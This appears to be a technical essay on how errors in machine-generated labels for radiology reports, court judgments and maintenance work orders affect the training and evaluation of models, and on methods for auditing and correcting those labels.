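Adding more false positives to the test labels lowered the AUC but raised the average precision, probably because average precision depends on how common the positive label is. A model that ranks patients at random has an average precision of about 0.10 if 10% of them are labeled positive and 0.20 if 20% are, so mislabeling more patients as positive can raise the score.

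### A copy of the labeler with a perfect score

Now suppose that the model in the pneumonia example has learned to copy the labeler exactly. It misses the same 100 pneumonias and raises the same 180 false alarms, so every one of its answers matches the test labels. The table compares it with three other models on the same 10,000 cases:

| Model | True sensitivity | True specificity | Observed sensitivity | Observed specificity |
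|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 83.3% | 98.9% |
| Corrects half of the labeler's errors | 95% | 99% | 91.7% | 99.4% |
| Exact copy of the labeler | 90% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Copy that also misses a sixth of the cases labeled "present" | 75% | 98.3% | 83.3% | 100% |

In the first three rows, better models score lower because each labeler error that a model corrects lowers its score. The last model finds only 75% of the pneumonias, but it has the same observed sensitivity as the perfect model and a higher observed specificity. A developer choosing between those two would pick the imperfect one, and a larger test set labeled by the same labeler would only make the developer more confident.

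Text models can reproduce the labels from their source almost exactly, as Smit and colleagues' model did after training on the output of the CheXpert rules.

Consistent errors can have the same effect in images. *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning* describes an experiment on finding calculus, or hardened plaque, in dental X-rays. The researchers took correctly placed boxes around the calculus and made all of them too small or too large, in some cases ten times the original area. A model trained on such boxes can learn to draw boxes of the wrong size, which would be scored as correct if the test boxes were distorted in the same way. The researchers concluded that testing on noisy data can hide the effects of noisy training data.

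Most image models will fall between the perfect model and the copy. Labeler errors unrelated to the image will lower their scores, while errors the models can learn, such as those on borderline hearts, may raise them. These effects can partly cancel out, so even an accurate overall score can hide a kind of case the model gets wrong.

### Tests of recent image models

The source of the test labels determines which errors affect a published score. Labels that a language model extracted from reports can be wrong because the model misread the report or because the radiologist left out a finding. Having people check the labels against the reports removes the misreadings, but the omitted findings are still labeled "absent". Experts who read the images without seeing the reports avoid both problems, although they make mistakes of their own.

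Researchers often use several kinds of test to evaluate large models. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) introduced Neuro-VL, which answers questions about brain scans and writes reports on them. They trained it on questions and answers that OpenAI's GPT-5 models had written from radiologists' reports. The table compares its tests with those of GreenRFM and of the much smaller X-ray models by Kreutzer and colleagues.

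| Model | Source of training labels | Tests on extracted labels | Tests on labels people checked | Tests on evidence outside the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreenRFM | Mainly Doubao | Chest and abdominal CT | Knee and spine MRI | Tissue samples, later scans, follow-up records |
| Neuro-VL | GPT-5 models | 12 of 17 main comparisons | | 5 of 17 main comparisons |
| Kreutzer's X-ray models | GPT-4o | | All test sets | Follow-up images, for uncertain labels |

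#### GreenRFM

*GreenRFM* reports these AUCs:

| Test | Source of the test labels | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Chest CT, CT-RATE | Reports | 0.848 |
| Chest CT, RAD-ChestCT | Described as human-curated | 0.780 |
| Chest CT, Anhui | Reports, read by two language models | 0.745 |
| Abdominal CT, Anhui | Reports, read by two language models | 0.732 |
| Knee MRI | Extracted from reports, then reviewed by people | 0.790 |
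| Spine MRI | Extracted from reports, then reviewed by people | 0.808 |
| Disease within five years | Follow-up records | 0.759 |
| Spread of liver cancer into small blood vessels | Tissue samples | 0.711 |
| Response to liver cancer treatment | Later scans | 0.716 |

The tests cover different findings, so a lower number doesn't necessarily mean a worse model or better test labels.

For the Anhui CT scans, *GreenRFM* kept labels only when Doubao and a second language model, Qwen, agreed on more than 90% of cases. The paper presents this as a filter against errors specific to one model, but it is weak for rare findings. If each model labels a finding "present" in 4% of reports, they can agree on 92% of reports without agreeing on any positive case. The filter also can't remove mistakes that both models make, and Doubao was already the main labeler for training.

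The knee and spine results are better evidence that silver labels are useful. The team trained new models on these MRI scans with silver labels and compared them with models that learned directly from pairs of scans and reports. Silver labels raised the AUC from 0.729 to 0.790 for knees and from 0.705 to 0.808 for spines. People had reviewed all the test labels, so copying the labeler's misreadings should not have helped. *GreenRFM* doesn't specify whether the reviewers looked at the scans or only at the reports, so the test may still miss findings that the radiologists left out of their reports.

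The tissue samples are the most independent evidence, since a laboratory examined the tumor itself. The model had an AUC of 0.711, compared with 0.594 for the same kind of network without GreenRFM's earlier training. But the test had only 76 patients, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.591 to 0.835. The team also retrained the model on tissue results from other patients before testing it. The result suggests GreenRFM had learned useful features of scans, but it doesn't show whether the model is right when it reports a hernia or an enlarged heart.

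#### Neuro-VL

Zhao and colleagues compared Neuro-VL with other models on 31,975 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions about brain scans. For scans with reports, GPT-5 models wrote the test questions and answers from those reports, much as they had written the training examples. For 22 public datasets without reports, the answers came from the diagnoses, annotations and lesion outlines supplied with the scans.

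Neuro-VL beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 16 of 17 combinations of a task and a group of datasets. Four groups have reports and three tasks each, so 12 combinations rely on answers from reports, while the other five rely on annotations. Neuro-VL therefore won at least four of the five that didn't depend on reports, and errors shared with the question writer can't explain those wins.

Errors shared by the training and test labels could explain part of the average lead of 15.9 percentage points, because 12 of the 17 results in that average come from report-based questions. If the GPT-5 models consistently misread a phrase, Neuro-VL could learn the misreading during training and be marked correct for repeating it in the test. Neuro-VL may also have benefited from practice with the style of the questions. Early versions were sensitive to how the answer options were worded, and Zhao and colleagues worried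 that the model was using linguistic shortcuts instead of the scans, so they trained it to describe the scan before answering.

The annotated scans are a limited test of blind spots. Where a dataset included lesion outlines, Zhao and colleagues used only scans with lesions larger than the dataset's median, to ensure the lesions were visible. If radiologists' reports tend to omit small lesions and Neuro-VL has learned to miss them, questions about these scans would not reveal it.

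Another test used 246 MRI scans on which experts had marked a brain tumor or a stroke. When the prompt suggested the wrong diagnosis, Neuro-VL gave an interpretation compatible with the right one in 90.2% of cases, compared with 44.5% for GPT-5.4. This is strong evidence that Neuro-VL relies on the image for these two diagnoses. A related test used 320 scans that radiologists had reported as normal, and counted any claim of significant disease as a failure. Neuro-VL succeeded in 96.1% of cases with a neutral question. However, this test would count a correct answer as a failure if the model reported significant disease that the radiologist had missed.

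A language model judged which of two written reports was closer to the radiologist's, and it chose Neuro-VL's over GPT-5.4's by 2.4 to 1. Zhao and colleagues had checked this judge against three experts who looked at the images from 200 examinations. None of the reports in that check came from Neuro-VL, so it can't show whether the judge is biased toward Neuro-VL's style.

*Towards Scalable Language-Image Pre-training for 3D Medical Imaging* (2025) describes HLIP, the earlier model on which Neuro-VL's image component is based. It reports results from the developers' own health system separately from results on public data, so readers can see whether an advantage persists outside the hospital that supplied the training reports. One internal evaluation covered 52 MRI and 83 CT diagnoses. On public brain scans, HLIP scored 63.4% at choosing among five diseases, compared with 40.6% for a more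 standard network.

#### Scores on CT-RATE

Many chest CT models are compared on CT-RATE, whose test labels come from reports. A model trained on reports from the same hospital may have an advantage because it has learned when those radiologists mention a finding. Hiatal hernia is a likely example, since Chinese radiologists considered only a third of CT-RATE's positive cases reportable.

*Auditable CT Phenotyping Through Report-derived Radiological Observations* (2026) compares a model called ACT with two older models, Merlin and CT-CLIP. The developers of CT-CLIP also compiled CT-RATE and trained their model on it. For hiatal hernia, CT-CLIP had an AUC of 0.706, compared with 0.580 for ACT and 0.561 for Merlin. On six other findings, including emphysema and enlarged lymph nodes, CT-CLIP scored slightly higher than ACT on one and lower on five.

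One would expect this pattern if CT-CLIP had learned the hospital's threshold for reporting a hernia. But CT-CLIP also trained on images from the same scanners and similar patients, which could help more with some findings than others. Scoring all three models against a new reading of the images by radiologists from outside the hospital would help distinguish these explanations.

Cleaning the labels by checking them against the report text can correct misread reports, but a model would still score higher for following the hospital's reporting habits. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026), for example, radiologists worked from the report text to label 100 random CT-RATE reports for all 18 findings and to review samples of cases in which the original labels and GPT-5.4 disagreed.

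*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) tests models against a radiologist's judgments instead of the labels. The radiologist looked at a reference X-ray and two others and chose the one that was clinically more similar to the reference, without seeing any labels or model output. A model scored a point when it made the same choice. The researchers did use the labels to select X-rays for the study, drawing equal numbers labeled "present" and "absent" for each of 20 findings, but not to decide the right answers. The test measures whether a model groups X-rays as a radiologist would, so it can't show how many pneumonias the model misses.

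## Legal and engineering records

Court judgments and technicians' work orders lead to labeling mistakes that are uncommon in radiology, where a radiologist writes a report to tell another doctor what a scan shows. A judge has to justify a decision to the parties and to any court that reviews it, so a judgment also sets out arguments that the judge rejects. A technician fills in a work order to document and close a job, and may know only that the machine runs again.

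### Statements that are not the decision

Here is an invented judgment from an employment tribunal, a court for disputes between workers and employers:

> The claimant says that her employer dismissed her because she was pregnant. We do not accept this. We dismiss her claim of unfair dismissal because it arrived two weeks late. If it had arrived in time, we would have found the dismissal unfair. Her claim for holiday pay succeeds.

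| Claim | Correct outcome | Likely wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy discrimination | Failed on the merits | Won |
| Unfair dismissal | Dismissed on procedure | Won, or failed on the merits |
| Holiday pay | Won | Lost |

The first sentence only reports the claimant's argument. Here the tribunal rejects it immediately, but in a real judgment the rejection can come many pages later, and a labeler given only an excerpt will miss it.

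A labeler can get the unfair dismissal claim wrong in two ways. It may record the claim as successful because the tribunal said it would have found the dismissal unfair, but the decision doesn't depend on that remark (lawyers call it obiter dictum), and the claimant gets nothing. It may also take the word "dismiss" to mean that the tribunal examined the claim and found it weak. The holiday pay claim gets the wrong label if the labeler assigns a single outcome to the whole case.

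The remark about unfairness is still the best evidence in the judgment for a model that estimates whether a dismissal was fair, even though it would mislead a model that predicts who wins.

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, wrote rules for an expert labelling claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. The rules reserve the label "dismissed" for claims that fail for procedural reasons, such as late filing. If the tribunal writes "the claim is dismissed" after a full hearing, the expert should label the claim "failed on merits". A loss with no stated reason gets the same label, so missing information is recorded as a finding on the merits.

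The team then merged these labels into a single class, "Loss", together with claims that were struck out, withdrawn or settled. A claimant who accepted a generous settlement therefore counts as having lost.

When a court has several judges, dissents can lead to wrong labels. The 18 US Supreme Court cases in *CuRIAM* (2023) have 32 opinions, because justices who disagree with the result or the reasoning can write their own. If the majority states that a law doesn't protect an employee, a dissent can state just as firmly that it does. A labeler that receives the dissent as a separate document may record the opposite of the court's decision.

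In contracts, an exception can reverse a clause. For example, a contract might say, "The supplier shall not share confidential information with third parties, except its auditors." The supplier may share the information with some third parties, but a labeler that relies on the first half of the sentence would answer that it may not. *ContractNLI* (2021) found that such exceptions lowered the accuracy of the models of its time, whether the exception was close to the rule or far from it. As with negation scope, the labeler has to work out how other words affect a clause, but in a contract those words can be anywhere in the document. If a clause allows access only to "Representatives", the labeler has to check whether the contract's definition of that word includes outside advisers.

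### Language-model labels for court decisions

Language models are good at finding the passage that states an outcome. In *Automatic Information Extraction From Employment Tribunal Judgements Using Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 extracted the outcome correctly from 99.6% of 260 judgments. Its accuracy was lower, though still above 90%, when it had to assign the outcome one of four labels. *Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 labeled sentences from court opinions about as well as trained students.

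Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, tried a harder task on French appeal rulings about where children live after their parents separate. The labeler had to report the living arrangement just before the appeal and the one after it. The earlier arrangement is hard to find because a ruling may recount several previous decisions, some of which another court has already changed. Zambrano labeled 500 rulings as the reference standard and tested Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and a group of law students against those labels.

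| | Decision before the appeal | Decision on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Child lives with mother: Llama correct | 234 of 251 (93%) | 279 of 285 (98%) |
| Child lives with father: Llama correct | 122 of 157 (78%) | 120 of 124 (97%) |
| Shared: Llama correct | 51 of 82 (62%) | 56 of 65 (86%) |
| Llama's kappa | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Students' kappa | 0.64 | 0.89 |

For the earlier decision, Llama missed 31 of 82 shared arrangements but produced no false positives. A longer prompt raised its kappa from 0.69 to 0.86, but Zambrano labeled the full dataset with the shortest prompt. The table shows the shortest prompt's results.

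Zambrano then trained models to predict the outcomes of 18,937 rulings from case features that Llama had also extracted. The best models trained on a single judge's rulings reached an F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for a general model trained on many judges, and Zambrano concludes that outcomes depend on who the judge is. But the test labels also came from Llama, so a model trained on one judge's rulings could score higher by reproducing the errors Llama makes on that judge's drafting style. Llama got only about 4% of the appeal outcomes wrong in the check, so this probably explains little of the gap unless the errors are concentrated in a few judges' rulings.

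The case features are a bigger worry because nobody checked them. One is whether each parent has a history of abuse, which Llama marked as present for fathers in 1,229 rulings. Parents in custody disputes accuse each other, and a court may describe an accusation at length before finding it unproven. Nobody knows how many of the 1,229 rulings contain a finding of abuse rather than only an allegation.

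### A rare legal label that was almost always wrong

*IntLawNER* (Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to mark references to treaties, resolutions, court decisions and other legal sources in about 3,000 sentences from international courts and the UN Security Council. Human reviewers then corrected the output. They left 89.6% of the final 8,094 references unchanged, and kappa between Claude and the reviewers was 0.964.

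That kappa covers only references whose start and end Claude marked correctly, about 2.7% of which had the wrong label. It leaves out 325 references that Claude missed completely and 318 that it marked with the wrong boundaries. When Skura and colleagues counted those too, the average F1 over the seven labels was 0.753.

The label "court instrument", which means a court's standing rules, such as the Rules of Court of the International Court of Justice, had an F1 of 0.044. Claude used it 282 times, mostly for things that weren't court instruments, and the published precision implies that only about eight of these labels were fully correct. The reviewers found 83 actual court instruments. Claude most often confused court instruments with references to decisions in particular cases.

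This blind spot seems to have come partly from how the team used Claude. For the silver labels, Claude had to select suitable sentences in batches as well as mark the references. In a separate test where it only had to mark the references, the same model had an F1 of 0.69 on court instruments without worked examples, though the test contained only 18 court instruments. Worked examples that contrasted similar labels helped much more with nonbinding declarations than with court instruments, raising F1 on the declarations from 0.18 to 0.71.

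The reviewers saw Claude's labels before making their own, so even the corrected agreement may be too high. Skura and colleagues trained two text models on the corrected labels. A model trained on the silver labels would probably have learned to label many court decisions "court instruments", because its input would have contained the same wording as Claude's.

Agreement between several language models also doesn't prove that their labels are correct. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.858 between three models from different companies that labeled privacy policies, but warns that the models probably share training data and may have the same weaknesses with legal text.

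### Training on silver labels from tribunal judgments

Watson and colleagues trained their models on 32,030 claims that DeepSeek v3.1 had labeled "Win", "Loss" or "Other". They tested them on 1,128 claims that an expert had labeled from the full judgments, so a model could not raise its score by copying DeepSeek's mistakes. For each claim, the models received a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, both of which a language model had extracted from the judgment.

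The best model, a simple classifier that used three-word phrases, had a macro F1 of 0.62. Law PhD students who specialized in employment law scored about 0.51 on the same input. The silver labels were good enough to train a model that beat these students, but the study can't show how much the labeling errors lowered the model's score, because Watson and colleagues don't report how accurate DeepSeek's labels were and didn't train a comparison model on expert labels. They could have trained one on part of the 1,128 expert labels and compared it with a model trained on the same number of DeepSeek labels.

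The students may also have lost partly because the models used clues in the summaries. A judge already knows the result when writing the facts of a case, and reviewers found wording that gave away the outcome in 26% of the test claims. DeepSeek picked out 200 revealing phrases, such as "claimant failed to". A model that used only those phrases still scored 0.56.

When Watson and colleagues removed the giveaway phrases and retrained the full model, its score fell only from 0.623 to 0.616. They take this as evidence that judgments contain other useful information. That may be right, but the list of phrases is unreliable and may well have missed other giveaways. In a check of 30 phrases, DeepSeek agreed with a law professor on 53% and with a PhD candidate on 67%. One listed phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", is just the start of the name of a common wage claim.

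If a phrase that DeepSeek misreads remains in the summary, the trained model can also learn DeepSeek's labeling errors from that phrase.

### What a work order leaves out

Maintenance records are short, and the person writing one usually has another job waiting. These entries are invented:

| Entry | Tempting label | What the entry supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Rpl PCB, tstd OK, RTS" | Circuit board failed | Someone replaced a circuit board, and the unit passed a test and returned to service |
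| "Radio cuts out in flight. Bench test NFF." | No fault | The workshop found no fault (NFF), perhaps because the problem comes and goes |
| "Cause: high vibration" | Vibration caused the failure | Something, perhaps a worn bearing, made the machine vibrate |
| "New battery, alarm still on. Replaced charger, alarm cleared." | Battery failed | The battery was probably a wrong guess |
| Work type "Preventive", text "bearing worn out, replaced" | Planned work, no failure | A bearing wore out, and someone chose a convenient code |

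A better language model can learn to interpret the shorthand in the first entry, but it can't determine from "NFF" whether the radio was faulty, because the workshop didn't know.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary reports from people involved in incidents, and an analyst assigns each report a single primary problem from 18 categories. Suppose an autopilot disconnects and the busy crew climbs past its assigned altitude. The analyst has to choose either the aircraft or the crew as the primary problem, and a pilot writing the report has some reason to emphasize the autopilot.

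According to *The record is part of the task* (Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026), the analyst also has information that isn't in the public narrative. A labeler that disagrees with the analyst may therefore have read the narrative correctly.

Ihshaish and colleagues also studied 5,792 repairs of a cockpit display at GE Aerospace. The correct labels, which of two assemblies the shop had replaced (or both, or neither), came from the parts records and not from anyone's prose. The team trained models to predict them from three texts written at different stages:

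| Text | Written | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's complaint | Before the shop saw the unit | 0.33 |
| Technician's report | After diagnosis | 0.78 |
| Repair note | During or after the repair | 0.91 |

Switching model types changed the score by at most 0.09. The customer can describe a blank screen but can't know which assembly is at fault, so any failed part a labeler extracts from the complaint is a guess.

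The team also examined 168 cases in which a model's answer, based on the technician's report, was marked wrong. They judged that the report and the parts record were inconsistent in 126 cases and that the model had made a mistake in 35. The reviewers knew that the model had been marked wrong and didn't look at cases it got right, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often reports and parts records disagree overall. A parts record also shows only what the shop replaced, which may not be what was broken.

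### Language-model labels for maintenance records

The largest recent check comes from wind power. In *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to label 16,316 work orders from 31 wind farms. The first author then checked the labels of 800 work orders against their text.

| Label | Approved |
|---|---|
| Affected system | 94.8% |
| Type of maintenance | 87.3% |
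| Action taken | 85.6% |
| Failure mode (what was wrong with the part) | 77.5% |

All four labels were acceptable in 58.8% of the work orders. One common mistake was adding detail that the record didn't support. In one case, an alarm improved after a replacement, which suggested a defect in a generator bearing, but GPT-5.4 named a specific kind of metal fatigue.

The opposite mistake was even more frequent for failure modes. The reviewer approved only 79 of 169 "not enough information" outcomes, because many of the other descriptions did contain a usable answer or showed that nothing had failed. These errors did not all come from the language model, because a fixed rule also marked the failure mode as unclear whenever the action was unclear. That rule accounts for 91% of the "not enough information" outcomes for failure modes in the full dataset. Some records did lack useful content, with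 closing notes like "work completed" or "see details".

GPT-5.4 often changed the maintenance type that staff had entered. The reviewer approved 65% of the changes in the sample. If that rate holds for all 3,541 changes from one named type to another, about 1,240 of them lack support in the text. The approval rate for unchanged types was 99%, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the reviewer accepted an unchanged type unless the text clearly contradicted it.

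In *Plant Memory* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b labeled 399 factory work orders and got 55.4% of the failure modes right, compared with 88.9% for a set of hand-written rules. The model relied too heavily on the work-type code, often classifying real wear failures as planned work because the order was coded "Preventive".

When the language model could overrule the rules, 99 failures disappeared from the records, and in the later diagnosis step the share of cases in which the system's first diagnosis was right fell from 82.1% to 75.0%. When the model could only fill gaps that the rules had left, diagnosis didn't suffer and accuracy on actions rose from 93% to 95%. The system has not been tested on work orders from a real plant, where unfamiliar abbreviations could reduce the rules' accuracy more than the language model's.

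Smaller studies that Malyi and colleagues summarize are more favorable to language models. GPT-4o-mini got 90% of actions and 95% of affected subsystems right in 48 service reports on radiotherapy machines. Fine-tuning on expert labels raised GPT-3.5's F1 on failure modes from 0.46 to 0.81, in a test of only 62 observations. Another team improved a classifier of offshore maintenance records with training examples that a language model invented, rather than with silver labels for real records.

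None of these engineering studies trained a model on silver labels and compared it with one trained on expert labels. The diagnosis result in *Plant Memory* is evidence that a consistent labeling error can harm a later step, but the other engineering results cover only extraction accuracy.

### What carries over from radiology

The findings about unmentioned conditions should carry over to legal and engineering records. A custody ruling that doesn't mention violence is weak evidence that there was none, and a work order that doesn't list a failure mode doesn't mean the part was sound. Rare labels are also at risk of error in every field, as the court instruments show.

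The labeler's blind spots probably pass into trained models more easily in law than in radiology, because legal models usually work from text, often the same judgment the labeler read or a summary of it. In engineering, the risk depends on the model's input. A model that sorts work orders also works from text, like a legal model, while one that predicts failures from vibration data is closer to an image model.

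Radiology differs most in how labels can be checked, because radiologists can go back to the image years later. Lawyers don't need an equivalent for the outcome of a case, because the judgment itself determines who won. An expert who reads the judgment correctly therefore has the true label, whereas a correctly read radiology report can still give the wrong one.

Civil courts in countries such as Britain generally treat a disputed fact as proven if it is more likely than not. A judge who is 55% sure that an employer knew about a pregnancy and one who is 99% sure can both write that the employer knew, with no hedge for a labeler to detect. The label "present" then means that the court accepted the fact, and there is usually no recording of the events to check it against.

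In engineering, the closest equivalent to an image is the removed part, if someone examines it before throwing it away. Sensor and alarm logs can help confirm that a turbine stopped, and parts records can confirm what the crew replaced, but neither necessarily shows why the part failed.

The figures from radiology shouldn't be reused for legal or engineering records. The probability that "likely" means a finding is present, or that an unmentioned finding is absent, already varies between findings and hospitals, and nobody has measured the equivalent for tribunal judgments or work orders.

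## Auditing and correcting the labels

Since error rates from other records may not apply, developers have to measure a labeler's errors on their own records. The standard method is to have experts label an audit sample, which the developer draws by a known rule. Cheaper methods use other models, or the labeler's own confidence, to choose which labels an expert reviews.

### Drawing the audit sample

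If an expert checks 300 random labels and finds no errors, the error rate across all the labels could still be 1%. At that rate, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Rates well above 1% are unlikely. In general, if an expert finds no errors in *n* randomly chosen labels, the overall error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*.

When a finding is rare, a 1% error rate among "absent" labels can mean that the labeler misses a large share of the cases. Suppose a labeler marks pneumothorax "present" in 2,000 of 100,000 reports, always correctly, and an audit of 300 of the other 98,000 labels finds no errors. The error rate among those 98,000 could still be as high as 1%. The labeler would then have missed 980 cases, and its sensitivity would be 67%.

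A random sample also contains few records of any unusual kind, such as reports that use the abbreviation "PTX". A stratified audit avoids this by dividing the records by a feature such as wording, hospital, or label, and drawing a set number from each group. Grouping by label ensures that enough records are checked when the "present" label is rare.

The results then have to be weighted. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 reports use "PTX". The expert checks 150 of them and finds 60 errors, then checks 150 of the other 98,000 and finds three. The raw error rate is 63 in 300, or 21%. Weighted by the size of the groups, it is

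0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 2% = 2.8%

The 40% figure shows a blind spot, while the 2.8% figure describes the dataset. Stratifying helps only with groups identified in advance, so every audit should include a simple random sample.

An expert can check a label against the report or the image, but only the image can reveal a finding that the radiologist left out of the report. If one expert reads the reports and another reads the images for the same cases, the developer can tell the labeler's misreadings from the radiologists' omissions.

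Experts make mistakes too. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), people marked factual errors in medical text. Agreement was poor between the first annotators and the adjudicators, and also between two styles of adjudication.

### Checking CT-RATE with language models

Language models can also look for errors in existing labels. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 relabel 24,434 chest CT reports from CT-RATE for 18 findings. GPT-5.4 agreed with the dataset's own labels on 96.4% of 439,812 labels, with a kappa of 0.884. Agreement varied widely between findings:

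| Finding | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Hiatal hernia | 99.6% | 0.986 |
| Pleural effusion | 99.2% | 0.965 |
| Lung opacity | 94.4% | 0.881 |
| Calcified artery walls | 92.7% | 0.811 |
| Lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes) | 79.4% | 0.309 |

Lymphadenopathy accounts for almost a third of the disagreements. Some reports mentioned only lymph nodes a few millimeters across, and in these cases CT-RATE had labeled lymphadenopathy "present" and GPT-5.4 had labeled it "absent". Others used the abbreviation "LAP" or gave a size without stating whether it was abnormal. A clearer definition of the label would probably settle many of these cases.

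Hiatal hernia had the highest agreement, even though radiologists at different hospitals seem to disagree about which hernias are worth reporting.

Two radiologists then judged samples of the disagreements against the reports:

| Disagreements reviewed | GPT-5.4 right | CT-RATE right | Both acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on other findings | 72 | 25 | 3 |
| 100 on lymphadenopathy | 91 | 8 | 1 |

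Replacing every CT-RATE label with GPT-5.4's would therefore improve the dataset but also introduce new errors. For the other findings, it would add about one error for every three it removed.

The team also tried a majority vote among GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, and DeepSeek V3.2. They compared the results with radiologists' labels for 100 random reports (1,800 labels). The last column is calculated from the published accuracies.

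| Source of labels | F1 | Kappa | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT-RATE | 0.938 | 0.923 | about 43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.951 | 0.940 | about 29 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.946 | 0.934 | about 32 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.945 | 0.931 | about 38 |
| Majority vote | 0.960 | 0.951 | about 25 |

The vote scored highest, but it had only about four fewer errors than GPT-5.4 alone, which could easily be chance.

All three models used the same prompt, which counted hedged findings as present and unmentioned ones as absent. If one of these rules is wrong for a finding, all three models will probably give the same wrong label. The 100 random reports could also show how often CT-RATE and GPT-5.4 were wrong on the same label, but Yamagishi and colleagues don't report that number.

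### Errors that models share

When two models give the same wrong yes-or-no label, they agree, so a review of disagreements never reaches the case. The size of this problem depends on how accurate the models are and how closely their errors are related. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors:

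both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of cases, and reviewing their disagreements exposes 90% of the better model's errors. If the weaker model repeats every error of the better one, both are wrong on 5% of cases, and the review exposes none of those errors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured between the answers of pairs of open-weight models, both are wrong on 2.1% of cases, and the review exposes 57% of the better model's errors.

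Choosing models from different companies may not help much. When Gorbett and colleagues used models' internal activations to judge claims, the correlation between two models was 0.26 if they came from different families and 0.36 if they came from the same family. But with one method, the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families than for the same family (8.9% against 9.8%). With another method, it was slightly higher (8.9% against 8.4%).

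Models can also share errors because they share a prompt and the software around it. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) used four open-weight models to search 15,600 annual reports of American companies for covenant thresholds, which are limits a borrower has agreed to, such as keeping its debt below four times its earnings. A pipeline that sent only disagreements to a person would have accepted about 89% of the reports without review.

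Two other language models then read a stratified sample of complete filings, and Gun settled the cases where they differed. Where all four original models had answered "no", an estimated 5% of the filings did contain a threshold. About one in eight filings with a threshold got a "no" from all four. The reviewers found 16 such misses in the main sample, and none was a clause that the four models had simply overlooked:

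| Why all four models missed the threshold | Filings |
|---|---|
| The prompt didn't ask for this kind of clause | 8 |
| The software hadn't selected the passage for the models to read | 5 |
| The threshold was a formula, and a later rule accepted only plain numbers | 2 |
| A page break split the sentence, so the software rejected the models' quotations | 1 |

The 5% figure depends on Gun's broad definition of a threshold. It falls to about 1% if only ordinary tests that a borrower must keep meeting are counted. The reviewers were also language models, so they may have missed some thresholds too.

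Gun also tested the effect of changing a shared rule. Counting loan agreements attached to the filings, as well as the main document, raised each model's share of "yes" answers by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points and cut the measured growth in these thresholds since the early 2000s from about 13 points to under 8. Disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points, so a researcher tracking only the disagreement rate would hardly have noticed the change.

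Adding more models to a vote helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which gives

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

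A vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors.

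Answering these questions is harder than reading most radiology reports, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to silver labels. But the same limitation applies, because a vote can remove an error that one model makes alone but not one that all of them make.

### Sending doubtful cases to experts

A labeler can also attach a confidence score to each label, so that an expert sees only the doubtful ones. In *RadAnnotate*, Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) tested this on chest X-ray reports. They trained four versions of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to find body parts, present findings, absent findings, and uncertain findings. They used 256 sentences to look for the lowest confidence cutoff at which each version reached a target accuracy. They then applied the cutoffs to 255 other sentences, which the paper calls reports.

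With lenient confidence cutoffs, the system accepted 90% of the sentences without review. Its output for these sentences scored about 0.86 for agreement with the experts, counting both wrong and missing items as errors. With strict cutoffs, it accepted about 55%, and the score rose to 0.92. The sentences it sent for review scored between 0.71 and 0.78, so confidence helped separate easy sentences from hard ones. No cutoff made the labels for uncertain findings accurate enough, so the team's rule was to send every sentence with such a label to an expert.

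Only items that the system finds get a confidence score, so if it misses an effusion, no low score triggers a review. At the strict cutoff for findings that are present, 98% of the labels were right, but recall was only 0.76. Raising the cutoff removes doubtful labels but can't recover findings that the system missed.

Checking confidence also misses the errors a labeler makes with high confidence. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) measured a related problem by sampling eight answers to each of several sets of medical exam questions. When all eight agreed, the answer was still wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three sets, and 79% of the time on the hardest set. Reading a report is usually easier than answering these questions, but agreement between samples still doesn't guarantee that a label is correct.

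Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 labels have low confidence and 20% of those are wrong, while 3% of the other 90,000 are wrong. Experts who review all 10,000 low-confidence labels correct 2,000 errors. The remaining 2,700 errors are all in high-confidence labels, and they are the most likely to come from the labeler's blind spots.

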